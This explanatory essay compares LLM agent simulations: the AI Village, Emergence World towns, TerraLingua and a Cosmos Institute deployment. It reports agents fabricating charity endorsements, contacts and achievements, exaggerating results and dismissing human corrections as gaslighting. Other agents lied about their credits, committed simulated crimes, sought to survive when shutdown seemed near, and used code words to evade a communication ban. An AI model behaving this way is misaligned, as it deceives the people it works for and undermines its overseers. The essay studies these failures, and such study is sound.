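The idea for the AI Village came largely from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote AI 2027, a forecast of AI's development told as a story. He pitched it in August 2024 to Sage, the charity behind AI Digest, according to his *My pitch for the AI Village* (2025). His original proposal had 100 agents, each with its own computer and its own goal, all streamed live, according to *Season recap of the village* (2025). Sage tried the format with four agents sharing one goal. In a fictional sketch of the project's future, Kokotajlo imagined 12 agents running around the clock by early 2026. The village had close to that many agents by then, but they still stopped after four hours.

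Smallville seems to have had little influence on the AI Village. Anyone planning a village of language-model agents by 2024 had probably heard of it, but the main parts of the AI Village's design have more direct sources. In *The AI Village* (2025), an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Adam Binksmith, who directs AI Digest, compares the way the agents shorten their notes with the approach in Claude Plays Pokémon, a live stream in which Anthropic's model played a video game. The software that operates the agents' computers is a modified Anthropic demo. A team member wrote in the comments on the recap that they preferred real-world goals to Minecraft and other game worlds because such goals are more like office work.

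Kokotajlo wanted a "qualitative benchmark", a way to see what agents do when nobody breaks a goal into steps for them. Some readers objected that AI companies could use it to improve their agents faster. He shared the worry but thought it was more important for the public to know what AI can do.

### Notes in place of a memory stream

Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes the loop every agent runs in. The prompt contains AI Digest's instructions about the agent's situation and tools, the agent's own notes, the latest chat messages, and its recent actions and accompanying thoughts. The model replies with one action, such as clicking at certain coordinates or posting a message. The server carries out the action, takes a screenshot and sends the next prompt.

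After every 40 actions, the software encourages the agent to consolidate its memory. The model writes down what to keep from its current context, the software adds this to the end of the notes, and a new session begins. When the notes get too long, the model must shorten them without removing most of its history at once. The notes remain when the goal changes.

An agent that notices a gap in its notes can ask a question about a range of dates. Another AI reads the full chat from that period and answers.

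| Part | Smallville | AI Village |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | Searched by the software for each prompt | Searched only when an agent asks |
| Memories in the prompt | Those with the highest scores | All of the agent's notes, plus recent events |
| Judging what matters | A formula and a rating from 1 to 10 | The agent's choice when it consolidates |
| How a memory drops out | Retrieval misses it | The agent leaves it out of its notes |
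| Reflection | Separate step, two or three times a day | Part of writing the notes |
| Plan | Daily timetable | Whatever the agent writes down |
| Goal | One sentence among many | Announcement in the chat and, later, a reminder in the prompt |

Tom Moreno failed to retrieve his memory of the party, but it was still in his memory stream, and a differently worded question might have brought it back. A Village agent receives all its notes every time, so it can't miss something in them that way. But if it leaves something out of its notes, it may never have a reason to search for it. Binksmith gives the example of an agent that stops noting that it has a Twitter account and never tweets again.

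A less obvious loss, according to Kozobarich, is that agents tend to keep their conclusions and drop their doubts when they rewrite their memory. A note that an issue is resolved then looks the same whether the agent checked or guessed. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the agents, wrote that its memory "preserves the conclusions and discards the generative middle".

The agents also write handoff messages, onboarding guides and lists of lessons learned, and store them outside their notes, but they seldom go back to them. Like Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its scratchpad in Vending-Bench, they learn some of the same lessons again.

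### A month without a reminder

AI Digest now usually announces a new goal on Monday and includes a reminder of it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that go into every prompt. Staff may send another one to four messages during the week to steer the agents. An agent still working on Monday's goal on Friday has therefore shown very little ability to keep to a goal without reminders.

Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that the system prompt contained no reminder of the agents' first two goals, which they pursued in spring 2025. The team announced each goal once, and the agents stuck to it for about a month.

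The agents' first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could. They collected $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, which was less than it cost to run them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised most of the money. It set up the donation page, tweeted, sent a press release and answered questions from the public. Anyone could write in the group chat in those months, and visitors got the agents to watch cat videos, program a game and give maths lessons in Spanish. According to the recap, the agents mostly returned to the fundraiser afterwards, though they spent much of their time writing documents about it.

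The agents chose the second goal themselves by combining suggestions from viewers. They decided to write an interactive story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. They wrote the story easily, but then spent about two weeks looking for a venue in San Francisco, ranking expensive ones in spreadsheets based on a $2,000 budget they had made up. Binksmith eventually suggested a park. Claude found a volunteer host through Twitter and email, and 23 people came to Dolores Park to hear the host read the story and to vote on what should happen next.

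The Village agents worked on their event for a month and invited people who were free to ignore them, whereas Isabella had two days and guests who agreed to almost anything. The agents also wrote the notes that kept them working toward the goal, so this counts as carry-over, and it is much stronger evidence of it than Klaus remembering an invitation overnight.

The event is better evidence about the group than about any one agent, though. Four agents discussed it every day, so it would have been hard for one of them to forget it. The visitors could also mention it, and the agents might never have found a place to hold it without Binksmith's help.

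AI Digest also gives the agents some weeks to do what they like. The reminder in their prompt is then presumably only that they are free to choose, so their choice lasts only if it stays in their notes. In August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used such a week to finish an eight-article newsletter. In October, the agents made generative art, news digests and bots that fetched pictures from NASA, according to AI Digest's timeline of the project. A Claude model wrote the timeline's summaries, which carry a warning that they may contain mistakes.

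In a few small cases, agents kept pursuing a goal after the official one had changed. In mid-October AI Digest had every agent build a personal website, but OpenAI's o3 also kept debugging a picture bot, apparently left over from the free week before. In July, after a competition to sell merchandise had ended, the agents spent a two-day holiday trying to fix their T-shirts, which they had accidentally offered in only one size each. Nobody seems to have asked for either piece of work. The agents could also have kept working on the T-shirts because they hadn't understood that the competition was over.

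### Goals that turned into something else

The merchandise competition is clear evidence that the goal steered the agents, since an agent without it would be unlikely to open a T-shirt shop. *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports total earnings of $200. Claude Opus 4 won with a profit of $126, compared with about $40 for its competitors. AI Digest closed the chat to the public halfway through, so visitors' advice contributed less to the later sales, but many of the customers were probably people who watched the Village.

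For other goals, the agents did something that resembled the assignment but missed its point. In September 2025 they had two weeks to run an experiment on human subjects, and they decided to study how an AI's personality affects people's trust in it. They recruited 39 of the 126 participants they needed. They then found that they had never built the different conditions participants were supposed to experience, so they had nothing to compare.

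The clearest case came in October 2025, when the agents' goal was to reduce global poverty as much as possible. They built a website where people could check which benefits they might be entitled to, and offered it to charities. Heifer International, a charity that works on hunger and poverty, sent a polite rejection, which may have been automatic. According to Kozobarich, the agents treated this reply as "social proof" that the tool was useful, and wrote in memory that all future outreach should mention it. The claim grew, and by the end they were telling other organisations that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people, and that it cut manual screening time by 90%.

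The agents still remembered poverty, but their goal had shifted from reducing it to getting charities to adopt their website, and then to making it look as if charities had adopted it. Each step had some connection to the one before, but an invented endorsement doesn't help anybody claim a benefit. Consolidation, which had kept the fundraiser going for a month, made this worse by preserving the false claim too. Once the agents' notes listed the supposed endorsement as something every message needed, it appeared in each prompt with nothing to show that it had begun as a rejection.

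There were other cases like Heifer. While working on poverty and, later, on a daily puzzle game, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained invented partnerships or users. Only dozens arrived, because the agents had also invented many of the addresses. AI Digest's staff now review the agents' messages to strangers and approve only those that offer the recipient substantial value.

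These discoveries led the team to examine 109,000 summaries of the reasoning that the models produced before acting. In 64 of the cases they found, about one per 1,700 summaries, an agent stated that it would make something up and then did so, for example by reporting a web address that didn't exist or an action it had never taken. This rate leaves out the many false claims that appeared without any stated intention to deceive, so it doesn't measure how often the agents reported falsehoods. Someone who reads an agent's reasoning to find out what it is trying to do would miss those claims too.

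### The contact list that never existed

While the agents were planning the San Francisco event, o3 told the others about a 93-person contact list that did not exist. The other agents accepted the claim, much as Isabella accepted her neighbours' ideas, and each lost more than eight hours to it, or at least four days of work at two hours a day.

According to AI Village's review, when o3 couldn't find real data, it filled the gap with plausible placeholders and later forgot that they were placeholders. Other agents copied claims like this into their own notes, so the group appeared to have several independent records of the same fact.

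The agents kept their goal here too. Writing to the people on the list would have been a sensible way to fill a park if the list had existed. The agents resembled the model in Arghal and colleagues' maze experiment, which often headed for the right square using a wrong map. But this was still a failure of resilience, because one confident suggestion led them to lose days that the event needed.

People couldn't always correct the agents' false beliefs. Kozobarich describes a day when the agents searched for a document they had hallucinated. When humans told them it didn't exist, they took this as gaslighting. Their logs showed that they had searched for and discussed the document, and they treated these records as evidence that it was real. One agent later wrote a history of the Village that presents the incident as the moment the agents learned to trust their shared experience over the people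 in charge.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar problem on its own. It kept misclicking during the merchandise competition and recorded the misclicks in its notes as software faults, so each new one looked like more proof that the system was broken. It spent most of two weeks failing to list a single product, and published a plea for help from a "trapped AI". Its reports also made other agents doubt their own computers. An agent without a memory would have misclicked too, but it wouldn't have accumulated two weeks of notes suggesting that trying was pointless.

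The late-2025 models generally stayed on task for longer than earlier ones, though they often became less effective once they had done the most obvious things. According to AI Village, both o3 and GPT-5 neglected assigned goals for weeks to work on spreadsheets, while GPT-5.2, which joined late in 2025, did not. Gemini 3 Pro kept going after setbacks without expressing despair as Gemini 2.5 Pro had.

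Changes to the Village may also explain some of the agents' improvement in staying on task. The public could no longer write in the chat, which ended the requests for cat videos, and at some point after the middle of 2025 AI Digest put the goal reminder into the prompt.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows a fairer comparison because it stayed in the Village and worked on the same goals as its successors. It played 8 matches in a chess tournament, while Opus 4.5 played 15. When the agents built a museum about their year, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 8 exhibits and Opus 4.5 produced 18. The newer model got more done, but these figures don't measure the quality of its work. The only wins by checkmate in the chess tournament came from agents that had used Stockfish, a chess program, to pick their moves.

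### Agents that couldn't tell when they were done

In July 2025, AI Digest had the agents design a benchmark for pursuing open-ended goals and then test themselves on it. They started with task descriptions, scoring rubrics and category schemes. Ten days later they were still writing them, and Binksmith told them he would love to see them actually "doing stuff". Claude Opus 4 then began producing a small web program about every 25 minutes, according to AI Digest's *Design the AI Village benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit*. This page, which an AI wrote, credits Opus 4 with more than 50 completed benchmarks. AI Village's review lists the same figure among the agents' exaggerations and reports that Opus 4 had completed only a fraction of that number.

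During the same goal, o3 noticed that a row was missing from the group's scoring spreadsheet. It began searching the spreadsheet's version history for the row on July 30 and was still looking when the goal ended on August 12. A person with the same notes would probably have retyped the row on the first afternoon. An agent can persist without making progress if it can't judge when a subgoal is no longer worth the effort.

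Kozobarich argues that open-ended goals give agents no reliable way to tell when they are done, so they invent their own signs of completion. This often leads to more and more preparation. When the agents discussed how they might use a tool for hiring humans to do physical tasks, their plan grew in about five minutes from a scavenger hunt to the "Global Data Mosaic". The new plan included buried time capsules, a chain story across continents, environmental sensors and a start that would follow the sun through 24 time zones, and o3 began a flowchart for the data. Each addition made some sense given the previous one. The agents worked on the project during a three-day holiday in August 2025 and spent two of those days failing to share a working link to its form.

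The agents also stopped too early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a run of short, broken sessions, promised each time that it would now make progress, and then quit 80 minutes before the end of the day. When one agent announced it was done for the day, others tended to follow. AI Digest eventually added an automatic message to prod idle agents. When Gemini 3 Pro's goal was to empty its inbox, it finished quickly by archiving every email at once.

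The weekly schedule hides much of this problem because AI Digest decides when each goal is over. The agents rarely have to make the judgments that closure requires, such as whether a charity campaign has run its course or a website has failed. The two seasons without a reminder don't show whether the agents can make these judgments, since both ended when the team moved on.

### One copy of each model

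AI Village calls these events "existence proofs", which show that an agent can behave in a certain way but not how often it does. The Village normally has only one copy of each model, with one set of notes. A fresh copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro might never have decided that its computer was broken, so the despair of the Village's copy may have come from the model, from the notes it happened to write in its first days, or from both. Joel Becker, one of the project's funders, raised the same problem in a comment on AI Digest's fundraising page, *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*. He called the effective sample size tiny and said he didn't know how far to trust the set-up, but he gave the project more money because he thought it could become good science.

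AI Digest has since checked one of those worries, that the Village's own software might hold the models back. For four months it ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 on software based on Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, and noticed no major difference in ability between the two copies. The Village's software probably doesn't hold the models back much on general tasks, though this conclusion rests on an impression rather than a measurement.

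The team has also given some of the Village's goals to a single agent, which was typically about as effective as the whole group. Cooperation sometimes made the group do worse, as with the contact list, but it helped in a contest to complete as many games as possible. Agents announced in the chat which games they were beating, and others copied them and scored more than they would have alone. When the team repeated the contest without this sharing, each agent stuck with the first game it had found.

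The single-agent runs are also relevant to carry-over, because if one agent can do as well as the group, reminders from the other agents may not have mattered much in the first two seasons. To find out, the team would have to run one agent for a month and state the goal only at the start.

AI Digest has released more than a year of transcripts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. Binksmith suggests that researchers could use them to find out which agents exaggerate their successes most, or how cooperation changes over time. To study purpose, a researcher could look for tasks that an agent took on by itself in the middle of a week, follow them through each rewrite of its notes, and count how many the agent still worked on after the next Monday's announcement. The picture bot and the T-shirts would be good places to start. The researcher could also compare how often agents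 wandered off task before and after the reminder was added to the prompt, while allowing for the effect of newer models.

Steering is harder to study from the Village's transcripts, because they include no comparison run in which the agent never had the goal. Deleting a note from a Village agent is as easy as deleting one of Isabella's memories in Smallville, but nobody can rerun the same weeks without the note, because the charities and customers the agent emailed have already replied.

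## 2026: Emergence World and towns where agents can die

Researchers can restart a simulated town as often as they can afford to and change one thing each time, which they can't do with the AI Village's past weeks. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) varied the language model across five copies of a town, keeping the roles, rules and starting conditions the same. Each copy had ten agents and ran for 15 days. They name Smallville as the pioneer of this kind of simulation. Little could happen to Smallville's characters, but an agent in Emergence World dies if it runs out of energy, and the other agents can vote to delete it.

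### Energy, credits and votes

The town has more than 40 places, including a library, a town hall and a police station. Its clock and weather follow New York's, and the agents can read real news and search the internet. They do everything through more than 120 tools, which are commands such as going home or writing a blog post. Many tools work only in certain places, and the software checks the agent's location before running them, so an agent can't do research in the library merely by claiming to be there. Project Sid's Minecraft was similarly strict, but its runs lasted a few hours at most.

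Each agent has meters for energy, knowledge, self-care and influence, much like a character in The Sims. Energy falls constantly, and every prompt includes the warning "YOU WILL DIE if it reaches 0%". To recharge, an agent has to go home and spend compute credits, the town's currency. It starts with three credits and can get more by pitching its recent achievements to the other agents, who vote on who deserves a grant, or by begging or stealing. It has to repeat these steps over days to stay alive.

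A law needs 70% of the votes to pass. A separate language model, the Town Hall Administrator, then puts it into effect, which can mean amending the constitution, adding a tool, or creating or deleting an agent.

Each agent in Emergence World had a role with a long-term aim, and every prompt included both. Lovely, the "community anchor", was meant to build a living culture with rituals and shared stories. The agents had no common task, whereas AI Digest gives the AI Village a goal for one to three weeks at a time, as Kozobarich describes.

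The agents have three kinds of memory, two of which have close counterparts in Smallville.

| Emergence World | Smallville | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Event record: time-stamped events, actions and dialogue | Memory stream | The agent decides when to search it |
| Diary: summaries of the agent's own experience | Reflections | The agent decides when to write and reread it |
| Relationships: a label, a level of trust and a history for each other agent | No separate store; the software searched the stream for memories of the person in view | The labels are in every prompt |

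Agents can also save long-term memories, write their deepest convictions into a file called the "soul", and keep a to-do list. They can mark tasks on the list as complete, which Smallville's agents couldn't do. However, the published outline of the prompt has sections for saved memories and the soul but not for the to-do list, so an agent might not see a goal written only on the list unless it looked there.

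### One town, five populations

Four of the towns each ran on a single model, and the fifth mixed all four models. Most figures in the table come from the paper, but the crime totals for Gemini, Grok and GPT-5-mini come from Emergence AI's own account, *EMERGENCE WORLD*. Crimes are punches, thefts and arson.

| Model | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | Votes on proposals | Articles added to the constitution | Confirmed deceptions |
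|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Moderate number, 55–85% in favour | 12 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | Few proposals | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 or 352 | Most votes of all, near 55% in favour | 15 | 12 |

In the Grok town, two agents were punching each other within hours of the start, and everyone was dead in about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents were almost entirely peaceful, but they died within a week because they didn't do what they needed to do to survive.

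The paper reports 237 crimes in the mixed town, while Emergence AI reports 352. The paper also gives the number of fires set by Flora, one of its agents, as both 28 and 56. The exact counts aren't very reliable, but the gaps between most of the towns are far larger than these discrepancies. Crime in the mixed town levelled off when seven of its ten agents were dead. That is a simpler explanation than those Akkil and colleagues suggest, which are that the agents were restraining themselves or had reached some natural limit.

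Although the prompt told agents not to vote for everything, the Claude town had a 98% approval rate, which looks like the agreeableness that made Isabella accept every idea for her party. But the voting rules may exaggerate that agreeableness. The proposer counted as a vote in favour, so with ten agents a proposal needed only six more votes to pass automatically. The 332 votes average 5.7 per proposal, close to those six. If voting stopped once a proposal passed, an agent who disagreed but arrived late never got to vote no.

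Fortune (2026) described the Claude town as a largely stable democracy with zero crime. The town also had the most confirmed lies. Agents told their neighbours they had no credits left and would shut down, when the town's records showed they still had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed that 18 such claims were false. They set aside 11 more false statements that belonged to experiments the agents had announced. The 29 statements came from about six episodes, since one plea sent to five neighbours counts five times.

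### What a death can show

The main thing Emergence World adds to a believability rating is a record of whether agents survive, which doesn't depend on a rater's judgment. An agent that talks sensibly but neglects its survival eventually dies. A rater might have found one of the GPT-5-mini agents perfectly believable on its third day, but that agent was dead by the end of the week.

The researchers also compared talk with action when they checked for bribery. In the Grok town alone, agents made about 25 offers to trade something for a vote and five offers of a bribe. Across all five towns, only two vote trades went through, and no bribe did. Sometimes the payment never came, and sometimes the other agent voted the other way or returned the money. Someone who read only the conversations would have overestimated the corruption, much as someone who interviewed Smallville's residents would have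 overestimated attendance at the party.

But survival is a poor test of what agents carry over from one day to the next, because the software repeated the danger warning and showed the current energy level at every turn. An agent that recharged on day 14 didn't have to remember anything from day 13. The prompt also ended with the agents' ultimate goal, which was to "live, explore, thrive, excel, evolve and find fulfillment".

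The need for energy seems to have steered some of the agents' behavior, since they would have had little reason to recharge or beg for credits without it. But the five towns had different models and the same goals, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the agents' day this need changed. A town where energy never ran out would have shown that.

The Gemini town is arguably better evidence of resilience than the Claude town, although Claude's looks more impressive. Gemini's agents all survived for 15 days amid theft, punches and burning buildings, whereas Claude's agents had neighbours who never robbed or attacked them.

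A death is also hard to interpret. The GPT-5-mini agents may have ignored the warning, or tried to earn credits and failed to work out how. Unlike Everitt and colleagues' block-stacking tests, Emergence World has no separate measure of what each model can do. Because grants depend on the neighbours' votes, an agent can also starve in a badly run town despite trying hard.

### How much the designers wrote

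The agents' instructions suggested some of the violence. The prompt listed punching among the ways to raise an agent's influence, then added that physical violence is criminal. The conflict mediator was told to "manufacture productive conflict", and the suggested methods included physical confrontations. The intelligence specialist was told to take what it could. These instructions can't explain the differences between the towns, because Claude's agents had the same roles and committed no crimes. But they make it harder to conclude that an agent who punched someone came up with the idea itself.

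Emergence AI concludes from the mixed town that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. Its main example is Kade, a risk researcher running on Claude. In the all-Claude town, Kade broke no rules in 1,826 actions. In the mixed town, Flora, who ran on Gemini, burned down Kade's home twice, and Kade responded by threatening Flora once and stealing from her twice. Those were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions. This looks more like retaliation than a learned norm, and Kade's rule-following seems fairly resilient.

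Grok's agents changed more, and in the other direction. They broke rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but in only 0.4% in the mixed one. Calmer neighbours may have restrained them, but the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and none of them was the conflict mediator, so part of the difference could come from their roles.

On day 12, Lovely, the other Claude agent in the mixed town, published a statistical analysis of 2,110 actions by the town's agents, citing four earlier studies from inside the town, one of them by Kade. She also registered four predictions in advance, with probabilities, and placed 47 bricks in a monument to the dead. The general direction came from the designers, since the prompt called science the "richest calling" in the town and her role was to preserve the town's history. But no instruction spelled out these actions, and the prompt didn't mention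 a monument or those four studies, so her actions are better evidence of carry-over than her survival is. Scoring her predictions later would have been evidence of closure too, but Akkil and colleagues don't report that she did.

Mira's case attracted the most attention. She and Flora had declared each other romantic partners, and together they committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 crimes. The other agents drafted an "agent removal act", according to ThePrint, citing The Guardian. Mira then cast the deciding vote for her own deletion, which she described in her diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence".

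Mira gave up her life despite a standing instruction to live, and she stated a reason. This is at least the form that closure would take, but a novelist might also end the story of a doomed arsonist this way. The vote happened only once, and it can't establish which reading is right.

### The seventh member who never arrived

A less dramatic episode in the mixed town is more useful for judging whether the agents acted with purpose. After several deaths, the agents proposed creating a new agent, Lux, which they called the seventh node, to serve as "metabolic auditor". The proposal passed and the town hall marked it as implemented, but Lux never appeared.

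The survivors spent several days preparing for the arrival anyway. They passed a welcome protocol and an act requiring the town to restore its founding history and archives. Kade and Lovely published a letter to the newcomer, titled "Your Arrival Changes Everything", in which they argued that a fourth member would improve the group's Byzantine fault tolerance. This is the ability of a group to reach agreement even if some members fail or lie. The standard result is that n members can tolerate f faulty ones only if

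n ≥ 3f + 1

so a group of three can't tolerate any, and a group of four can tolerate one. The project had a sensible purpose, and the agents could state it correctly.

The recruitment project also passes some of the tests. The designers never told the agents to recruit anyone, yet the project guided them for days, which is good evidence of carry-over. It's less clear which memory kept the project going, because the proposal, the protocol and the letter were all public and the agents could have kept reminding one another. The project also steered what the agents did, since they would have had little reason to write a welcome letter unless they expected a new neighbour. The evidence on resilience is thin. The agents did try again after the town rejected or abandoned earlier drafts for recruiting new members, but the paper describes no serious attempt to draw them away from this project.

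Every prompt listed the town's residents, and Lux was never on the list. The agents could have gone back to the town hall to ask why, but they kept adding to the welcome. They even had a new tool for Lux's audits, which they used three times. This resembles the AI Village agents' habit of preparing more and more instead of checking whether the main thing had happened.

The agents weren't entirely to blame. The Town Hall Administrator was supposed to create Lux, and the logs contain no sign that it did. Since the official record listed the proposal as implemented, an agent that trusted the record had no reason to submit it again. Akkil and colleagues count one agent's statement about Lux as verified misinformation because no such agent existed, but the agent making the statement may have believed the official record.

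### Small models, a vendor's study and a sequel

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times, which is better than Smallville's single run. They report that each town's overall fate was the same every time, though the numbers varied. But they publish figures for only one run per town, so readers can't see how much variation there was. They make no statistical claims about which model is better.

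The researchers also used cheaper models rather than the best in each family, because ten agents running for 15 days make a great many model calls. The Grok version didn't reason before answering. The deaths of the Grok and GPT-5-mini agents therefore don't show what the strongest models from those companies would have done.

The researchers work for a company that sells agent systems to businesses, according to Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds*. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, used the results to argue that language models need a separate safety layer based on mathematical proof. He may well be right, but the deaths and arson in the five simulated towns are also good publicity for a company making that argument. The paper is more careful than the announcements, and the researchers released their prompts and logs, so others can check the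 story of Lux.

A sequel in September 2026 used stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to Gazzetta's Greek news report *Πράκτορες ΑΙ δημιούργησαν τη δική τους ακατάληπτη γλώσσα σε ψηφιακό κόσμο (vid)*. The Grok town again collapsed on the fourth day. This time the researchers also staged phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. Barkley (2026) reports in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* that agents accepted false claims without checking them and voted to "kill" one of their own. When agents thought people might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive.

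Gazzetta reports that when Claude's agents were forbidden to communicate with outsiders, they stopped using the word "contact" and carried on in code. If so, they kept pursuing their aim after a direct order to drop it, which would be worrying. This would be hard to confirm from the messages alone, because by the researchers' count more than 40% of the messages in that town and two others had become unintelligible.

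### Candy, signs and a false dawn

TerraLingua, an open-source simulation framework from Cognizant's AI lab, also makes agents work to stay active. Cognizant's *Trick, Treat, or Trust?* (2026) describes a Halloween version with eight house owners and eight monsters, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Every step used one unit of energy, and a candy restored six. The owners started with 14 candies each and the monsters with one. An agent that ran out of energy became a ghost.

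The agents had short private memories, but they could leave public signs that anyone could read or rewrite. Reverend Silas Crane used his sign to call Amenhotep, a mummy, a deceiver. Amenhotep posted an account of the candy he had received, and Silas withdrew the charge after reading it. Another sign owner, Ebenezer, had a memory of giving Amenhotep a candy but never updated his sign, which still listed the mummy as refused. Residents rewrote Agatha's welcome sign more than 20 times and often erased one another's messages, so a goal written on a public sign would last only until someone replaced it.

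Then several agents began to act as though the night was over. Ebenezer announced that dawn had broken, others exchanged farewells, and Agatha gave away her last candy. But the simulation had not announced dawn and was still running. Grendelyn, a monster with five units of energy and no candy, noted that energy no longer mattered because the night was ending. She later became a ghost while other agents still had candy.

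Mixed-town agents kept preparing for Lux after the town hall had marked the job as done. Grendelyn made the opposite mistake and stopped attending to a need she still had. In both cases the agents relied on what others had said or recorded instead of checking the list of residents or the energy meter, which would have corrected them. Cognizant cautions that this was one run with one model, and that the false dawn may not have been the only cause of Grendelyn's death.

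### Agents for 239 residents

In June 2026, agents at a month-long gathering in Northern California served people's purposes instead. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, a report by one of the organisers, describes how 239 participants each had an agent with its own memory. The agents recommended events, replied to invitations and looked for people their owners might like to meet.

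Some agents did help carry their owners' intentions forward. One participant had forgotten a talk he wanted to attend until his agent reminded him. Another person's wish for a trip to the coast passed from agent to agent until somebody organised a group. In these cases the agent worked as a better diary because it could look for a chance to act on an intention, though the owner still decided whether the intention mattered.

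Participants told their agents 505 things they wanted, and the software found 9,688 possible connections. It proposed 572 of these to people, and 147 led to a conversation, a narrowing much like the one for Isabella's party. Successful negotiations between agents typically took 4.9 seconds, while the median time for both people to agree was 20 hours. Starting a conversation is a modest success, and some participants soon had more promising meetings than they had time for.

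The agents also allocated a $10,000 community fund. Participants created 82 AI personas with written values, and the personas judged 35 proposals, ranging from a medical imaging study to a bucket hat made from recycled fishing nets. Nobody asked the owners to confirm the final allocation. One owner wrote that the persona had voted "pretty much how I would have", and another had to correct a vote. Other agents invented personal details about their owners or credited them with ideas they never had. Such an agent could spend the whole month faithfully pursuing a goal its owner never wanted.
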